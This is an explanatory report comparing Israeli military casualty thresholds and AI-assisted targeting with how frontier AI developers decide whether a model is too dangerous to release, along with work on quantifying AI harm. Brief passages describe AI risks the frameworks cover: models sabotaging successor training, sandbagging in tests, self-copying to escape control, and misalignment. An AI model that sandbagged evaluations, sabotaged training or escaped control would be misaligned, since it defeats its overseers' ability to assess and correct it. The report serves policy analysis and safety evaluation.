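| Several occasions | Senior Hamas commanders | More than 100, with approval from senior generals or politicians | Kingsley; +972 Magazine |

By late January 2024, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that would endanger more than 10 civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. This limit was still far looser than the prewar rules.

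The Israeli military (IDF, 2025) denied that it had given officers sweeping authority to endanger 20 civilians in each strike. It said that its thresholds determine which level of command must approve a strike, and that every commander must still judge whether the particular attack is proportionate. The American limits worked the same way, at least on paper. The disagreement is over whether officers made that separate judgement. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist" for strikes on junior fighters.

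The IDF also said it had never authorised an attack expected to endanger more than 100 people if the only aim was to kill a single commander. That denial doesn't cover attacks on a commander together with other fighters or a military site, which the IDF confirmed it had carried out despite the possibility of many casualties.

Former soldiers made similar allegations in October 2026. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026) reports veterans' statements that the rules allowed hundreds of civilian deaths to kill one Hamas member, and one veteran referred to authorising 300. *From "Naza" to the Bombing Rooms* (2026), published by the Palestinian Information Center, a partisan outlet, summarises an investigation by Yaniv Kubovich in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. According to this summary, the investigation found that strikes expected to harm 20 civilians could go ahead without senior approval. "Naza"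 is a Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage.

Sources disagree about which strike the figure of 300 refers to. +972 Magazine's source linked it to an attack on Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October 2023. The Jerusalem Post's *The mystery of the Ibrahim Biari '300 NAZA' case* links it to the strike on Biari, another commander, later that month. Airwars estimates that the strike on Biari killed around 126 people, most of them civilians, but this doesn't establish how many deaths officers had approved beforehand.

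### Reviews of 20 seconds

Lowering the rank of acceptable targets expanded the list from dozens to tens of thousands. The military used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days, and five officers told Kingsley that many of the people looking for new targets were encouraged to propose a certain number each day.

According to +972 Magazine, an AI system called Lavender supplied many of the names. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on data such as phone contacts and changes of address. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to rely on the list without examining the underlying intelligence.

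A senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This check could not catch what he said was the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 37,000 hours, or more than 18 years of full-time work, at an hour each. An army that wants to attack the people on such a list quickly must either find many more reviewers or accept very short reviews. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. But B. also said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and the error rate among them was probably higher.

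The IDF told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender's output is only an aid, and that an analyst must examine every target independently. Kingsley found that practice varied. Some officers confirmed a target only after overhearing the person talk about a role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in their units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm a target. The IDF replied that it knew of no such cases and that any would breach its rules.

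Volume also weakened the casualty estimates. When officers lacked time to watch a building, they used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and estimated from phone signals how many residents had left each one. They assumed the building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. On 16 November 2023 Israel struck a house in the largely deserted Zeitoun neighbourhood, where 16 people had lived before the war. If 80 percent of the neighbourhood had left, for example, the model would have predicted about three people inside. Two brothers who survived said that relatives had moved in, bringing the number there to 52, and that at least 42 died.

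American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that the model was inaccurate. The IDF says its methods have had high accuracy rates, but it gave no figures in its reply. Eleven officers told Kingsley that reviews after strikes rarely included an attempt to count dead civilians, so there was little to check the model against. By August 2026 the military's fact-finding body had reviewed about 150 "exceptional operational incidents", according to i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026). By comparison, Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks of the war alone.

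### Why a limit per strike doesn't limit the total

With a limit of 20 civilians per strike, 1,000 strikes can put 20,000 civilians at risk without any strike needing a more senior approver. The total depends on how many targets qualify, and the order of 7 October both expanded the set of targets and raised the limit.

At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, the Israeli command ordered that strikes in Gaza could together endanger up to 500 civilians a day, enough for 25 strikes at the full limit of 20 civilians each. It removed this cap two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal. The IDF says that the law of war sets no limit on the number or pace of lawful strikes. This is correct, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack, so any cap on the total has to come from policy. The IDF does not argue that some other number held the total down.

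The order and the arithmetic show that the total had no cap. The death toll suggests how much this mattered, though it can't separate the effects of the missing cap and the higher limit. In October 2023, Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. It had never recorded even a quarter as many such strikes in a comparable period anywhere.

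A limit can also become an allowance, with officers treating any number below it as already approved. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that officers might see the cap of 500 a day as a quota to reach. Israeli officials said the cap was meant to restrict the number of strikes. Nobody has shown that officers tried to reach 500 in the two days it lasted.

The idea that officers treated the limit per strike as an allowance has more support. A. said the message to officers was "You are allowed to kill them along with many civilians." Several of +972 Magazine's sources said the army applied the number to all suspected junior fighters without weighing each case. B. recalled that when the limit fell to five, attacks became very difficult because officers could no longer bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army later raised the limit again. His account suggests that officers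 had been making use of the higher limit and that a low limit did stop strikes. All of this testimony is anonymous, and the IDF disputes its central claim. Checking whether casualty estimates rose when the limit did would be a stronger test, but the military has not published the estimates.

In the American campaigns, more precise weapons should have reduced the danger to civilians, but Lewis told Khan that "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians". Commanders used them to make attacks that they could not have made before, such as strikes in city streets. Under a limit of five expected casualties, a weapon that cuts a strike's estimate from eight to four saves four if the strike would have happened anyway, but adds four if it would not have. AI safeguards could have the same effect if a developer used each improvement to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

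## How do AI labs decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release?

The leading AI developers test what a new model can do, compare the results with written descriptions of dangerous abilities, and leave the judgement to their own executives.

The three most important policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 2026; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since April 2026; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious level. OpenAI does not appear to have released a replacement since.

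### What the companies test for

Anthropic sets four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second concerns new weapons. Anthropic asks whether a team with millions of dollars could use the model instead of having to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

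The third threshold covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. Whether a model meets it depends on how people use the model as well as what it can do, because a system without access to anything important has little to sabotage. The fourth threshold covers models that automate or dramatically speed up research, especially AI research, and none of the four covers cyberattacks.

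OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, with two risk levels for each. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI gives a risk its own thresholds only if the risk passes five tests, one of which is that the relevant ability is measurable. Nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves to escape control did not pass all five, so they are on a second list, where OpenAI promises research and some precautions but sets no level that would stop a release. The Joint Chiefs of Staff left secondary explosions out of the casualty formula for a similar reason, with deadly results in Mosul and Hawija.

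Google DeepMind's framework defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes further measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that, of twelve developers, only Google DeepMind covered all four risks assessed: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version added another set of capability levels and merged AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

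In the framework that the study assessed, Meta starts instead with a catastrophic outcome, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended large company, then describes how an attacker might cause it and which abilities a model would have to supply. This is closer to the military method, which starts with the people who could be hurt. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, dropped them. Grok 4, which xAI released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

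### What a threshold describes

Whether a model crosses a threshold for AI research depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

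OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a much larger change than Anthropic's threshold. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Another is to develop an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would still be short of Critical on the speed measure. The two companies also measure from different starting points.

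Anthropic rewrote its version of the threshold in July 2026 to settle a case that had come up in discussion. The threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research but other things slow it down, leaving overall progress level. The company reasons that this trend might continue. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A baseline matters just as much when the threshold concerns uplift. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose ten successive models each raised a novice's chance of making a weapon by one percentage point over the model before. No model would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but the tenth would show a ten-point increase over a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline therefore reveals a gradual build-up, which the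 Pentagon's limit per strike could not.

These thresholds still describe what a model can do. Anthropic does include a scale of harm in its threshold for new weapons, since the weapons must be able to cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the test is whether the model can substitute for the expert. Nobody has to estimate how many people would try to build such a weapon or how many would succeed.

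### When the evidence is unclear

Under the NCV, a poorly supported casualty estimate went to the same approver as a well-supported one. AI developers have given more weight to uncertainty, though partly by choice rather than because a rule required it.

OpenAI has one firm rule for handling doubt about a model's abilities. If a model seems to be "sandbagging", which means performing worse in a test than it would in real use, testers must either find a way round the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. OpenAI also acted on doubt in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. From then on it monitored all use of Astra with software tools, where it had previously required this only for one kind of training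 and for tests, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical level, more than three weeks after the extra monitoring began.

Anthropic asks for an argument instead of a test score. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance because the best ones kept changing. Its policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue at each threshold, for instance that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A good argument can include evidence that no single test captures. But it can be hard to agree on whether an argument is good enough, and Anthropic admits that developers' judgments may differ widely.

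In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of its AI research threshold that applied at the time, but added that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later differed from Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had now met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones,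 according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the difference matters because Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a particular model has crossed this threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report. Otherwise, the company has to arrange one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its board members, asks for it.

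### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule them

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Anthropic centers its process on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all its released models. Its experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

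Those two bodies must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Anthropic's approval tiers therefore depend on the kind of argument its executives use, whereas the military's depended on the size of the casualty estimate. If the executives judged the risk from a very dangerous model to be low, they would make the decision and the board would hear about it afterwards. The rule does make it harder to excuse a risk by pointing at competitors, which is tempting in a race.

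The reports also cover some decisions that Anthropic has already acted on. Anthropic doesn't publish a report with each new model, and each report must cover important decisions to use models inside the company since the previous one. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions, and Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

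Google DeepMind's approval chain is harder to describe. Earlier versions of its framework had internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve the response when a model reached a dangerous level of capability. The 2026 version added a governance section, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

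| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds, mostly abilities | High and Critical abilities in three areas | Capability levels in several areas |
| Who recommends | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group | Internal staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal councils, in earlier versions |
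| Who else has a say | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk is central | Board can reverse a decision | Little outside accountability |

All the people in the second and third rows work for the company whose model they are judging. Outsiders mainly serve as reviewers. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review, the Trust must approve the reviewer, who must not have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on business from AI developers. The reviewer receives a nearly unredacted report and may publish criticism, but cannot stop a release. For METR's review, Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the removals affected METR's findings.

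Anthropic's public Risk Reports omit some sensitive details, and the company has to disclose each omission. At least 200 employees see the full text. The reports state their conclusions mostly in words rather than numbers. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, headings describe the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe hidden misalignment throughout a model as "very unlikely". The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude is the model family being assessed. When OpenAI releases a model, it reports its test results and its reasons for the release.

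### Harm figures in company policies and laws

OpenAI is unusual in giving a figure for harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

State laws set a much lower threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 sets it at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

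A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 60 people would therefore count as a catastrophe under California's definition, but it would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic doesn't use a figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with examples such as threats to human existence, and addresses California's numbers in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has a second document, which explains how the company meets California's and the EU's legal requirements, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own approach, according to OpenAI (2026).

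None of these figures is paired with a maximum acceptable probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 5,000 deaths and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The expected number of deaths is 50 for the first and 0.005 for the second, yet both models pose a risk of severe harm by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't quantify what is sufficient. California's law refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", which excludes far-fetched scenarios but also sets no maximum probability.

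Chauncey Starr's upper bound for nuclear power included a yearly rate of deaths. A developer could add a yearly rate to its definition of severe harm in one sentence, but it would then need a way to estimate the probability for each model. Even without a rate, staff can use the figures to decide which scenarios to analyse, and outsiders can use them to see that OpenAI's policy is aimed at much larger disasters than those covered by California's legislation.

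### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further than these laws on how a company should decide. Developers of the most capable models can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company must write down in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justify the method. For each major risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. The company may go ahead if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise must take action, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

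The safety margin allows for poor evidence, which the NCV failed to do. But the Code lets each company choose its own criteria, so two companies could accept very different levels of risk and both comply.

The Code is more specific about responsibility. A company has to assign four jobs: overseeing risk at board level, owning each risk at executive level, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking independently that the system works. The executive who does the monitoring should not also run research or product development. This would give a developer a clear answer to who is in charge, which the Americans lacked on the night they missed Mullah Omar. However, the Code assigns the jobs to positions, and the company fills those positions with its own people.

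OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document, follows this outline. It has sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on who is responsible for what, and it sets out tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control.

### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

The most detailed outside assessment so far is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025. SaferAI's researchers scored twelve policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the greatest risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths from biological weapons.

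Each criterion gets a score from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria have different weights, but the four groups they belong to count equally. Anthropic has the highest total, 34 percent, which is the average of its group scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent.

| Developer | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
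|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best practice on every point. It would score three times the median, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices. They have the most room to do so in governance, where only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

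Borrowing would help much less with deciding how much risk to accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, and the researchers found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. No company published probability or severity scores for the scenarios it had identified, or committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not thought of.

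These scores should be interpreted with caution. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 percent. The researchers scored what companies had written, not what they did. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A company could also score well with thresholds that were far too high. Other assessments rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a company's wider safety work, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

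The scores are also out of date for at least two of the companies. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, but Anthropic completely rewrote it in February 2026, and Google DeepMind has also published a new version of its policy since the assessment. The finding on risk tolerance is less outdated, since Anthropic still declines to define catastrophic risk with a number and OpenAI's framework has not changed.

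### How much does a framework bind the company that wrote it?

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". A company that promises to reduce a risk sufficiently, and also decides what is sufficient, can't break that promise in any obvious way.

SaferAI's researchers argue more broadly that most developers use optional wording for important steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now. As a result, outsiders can't predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better for a company's own planning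 than for holding it to account.

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments."

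Anthropic defends this by arguing that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stopped, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else. It also argues that detailed lists of safeguards quickly become outdated, and that third parties should ideally decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is adequate.

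This is a reasonable defence of not promising to stop alone, but it doesn't address SaferAI's complaint that outsiders can't check the promises that remain. Anthropic comes close to agreeing with that complaint when it says it would prefer third-party judges. The policy's firmest parts cover procedure, such as who must approve a report, when it must be published, and how staff can report violations without retaliation. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

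California's Senate Bill 53 gives these promises some legal force by letting the state fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though SaferAI's researchers note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The fine could discourage companies from making clear commitments, because it is easier to prove that a company exceeded a measurable limit than that it failed to act "as appropriate".

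## Can the harm from an AI model be put into numbers?

Researchers have begun to estimate how many deaths or how much economic damage a dangerous AI model could cause in a year. Their ranges are very wide, with the top sometimes more than 200 times the bottom. Estimates this rough are often not enough to settle who should approve a release, but they can help a developer set its capability thresholds.

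### The case for harm thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made an early and detailed case for limits based on both how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. For example, a limit might cap the rise, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage.

Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But regulators disagree on how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry.

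Koessler and colleagues argue that a harm threshold addresses what society cares about, while a capability threshold relies on a proxy. A harm threshold also puts different dangers in the same unit, so a company can see whether it is being much stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. If executives fix the limit in advance, they can't wait to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

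The main argument against harm thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the harm reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that a company decide how much harm is acceptable, work out which capabilities would cause more than that, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. Release decisions would still depend mainly on the capability thresholds. They also suggested a rule similar to the casualty cutoff, under which a company whose estimate exceeds a harm threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release.

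Since 2024, researchers have built several models of this kind, but the leading developers still base their release decisions mainly on capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to model their major risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on which methods qualify.

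### From a scenario to a number

SaferAI has published the most explicit recipe. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin with a scenario, which specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. They then calculate:

**yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success**

Modellers estimate the harm twice, first for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI and then for a world in which they have the model. The difference is the harm that the model adds. Koessler and colleagues point out that this difference has to be absolute, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from sharks.

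Modellers estimate each factor without AI from crime data, past cases and expert review. They then ask experts how each factor would change if an AI model could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible totals.

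An attack usually has several stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose there are five, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance of completing the attack is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If modest help from AI raises the chance at each stage to 60 percent, the chance of completing the attack more than doubles, to 0.6^5, or nearly 8 percent.

Mistakes also multiply. An expert who overestimates how much AI helps with one stage will probably overestimate how much it helps with the others. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat the factors as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

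### What the models have found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage.

Nine security experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they compared both methods, the AI's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. As a result, the two methods could differ more than tenfold on how much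 AI increases the total damage. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask AI models to judge how dangerous AI models are.

The estimates can leave doubt even about whether AI increases or reduces the damage. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the worst outcomes. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

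*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models an epidemic started with a biological weapon by one person or a very small group. It assumes a future trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 percent range for the 14,000 estimate is 1,200 to 305,000.

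Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median was 8,000 deaths a year, with a range of 550 to 250,000. The reviewers broadly agreed with Righetti on the middle of the range but were no more certain than Righetti was.

This is the indirect use that Koessler and colleagues had in mind. Righetti took an ability that a trial could measure and worked out roughly how much harm would follow. A developer could use the result to judge whether to set a threshold at 10 percent of graduates or at 1 percent.

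A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts to estimate the annual probability of any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that increase of 1.2 percentage points comes to 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

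### What the trials have found

All these models depend on how much AI helps a person do something difficult, and researchers can test that directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet plus the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

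Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Other results suggested some benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62).

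Beginners gained far more from AI in computer-based tests than in the laboratory trial. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy on biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A developer that put the computer result into a harm model would get a much higher estimate than one that used the laboratory result. The laboratory trial should count for more because it is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

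A bigger trial would narrow the range only slowly. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise of 0.2 percentage points from a success rate of 6.6 percent would take about 250,000 people in each group. A rise that small can still matter a great deal when each success could kill thousands.

Laboratory trials are also slow compared with release schedules. A researcher who helped run the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out during the trial. The researcher suggests holding such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. The trials may also understate the danger, since attackers could have months to learn to use a model well or to build tools around it.

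Experts supply many of the numbers in harm models, so the accuracy of their estimates matters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results beforehand. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists predicted 40 percent and superforecasters 16 percent, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

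After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. This is a rare case in which researchers could check an input to these risk models against an outcome. The results suggest that the experts were too pessimistic about the AI models of 2025, at least when beginners use them. Nobody has run a comparable check on the steps between a laboratory success and an epidemic.

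### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects 20 attempts a year at some kind of mass-casualty attack, whether or not it releases its new model. Each success would kill 10,000 people. The developer's best guess is that the model would raise each attempt's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. Releasing the model would then add 20 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 400 expected deaths a year.

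The total of 400 deaths a year is an average over many years. The model adds 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years on average, and each attack would kill 10,000 people. In most years the model would cause no deaths.

Now suppose the rise could be anything from 0.02 to 2 percentage points, and the company has three sign-off tiers. A safety officer can approve a model expected to cause up to 100 extra deaths a year, the chief executive can approve up to 1,000, and anything higher goes to the board.

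| Rise in the chance of success | Expected deaths added per year | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 40 | Safety officer |
| 0.2 points | 400 | Chief executive |
| 2 points | 4,000 | Board |

Each of the three estimates puts the same model in a different one of the three tiers, and none of them is unreasonable. The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, and Righetti's range is even wider.

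The company also has to decide which figure to compare with the limits. If the three rises in the table are equally likely, the average is (40 + 400 + 4,000) ÷ 3 = 1,480 deaths, so the decision goes to the board. If the company uses its middle estimate of 400, the decision stays with the chief executive. Staff who can choose the figure can therefore choose the approver without changing the evidence.

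An estimate with a wide range can still determine who makes the decision, unless the range crosses a limit. If a developer estimated that a model would add between 1,200 and 305,000 deaths a year, the decision would go to the board whichever figure in that range was correct.

### Is a rough number worse than a description?

Sceptics think a number built from guesses is worse than an honest description of what an AI model can do. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the importance of hands-on skill make it hard to quantify how much AI helps, or even to set a credible baseline. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that a detailed risk model resting on poor data gives a false sense of accuracy, because a small change in a weak assumption can greatly change the result. By contrast, testers can at least try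 to find out whether an AI model helps a science graduate complete a particular laboratory task.

The casualty cutoff gives the sceptics some support, because the military applied it to rough estimates as if they were exact. An AI company's executives could just as easily forget the range around an estimate of 400.

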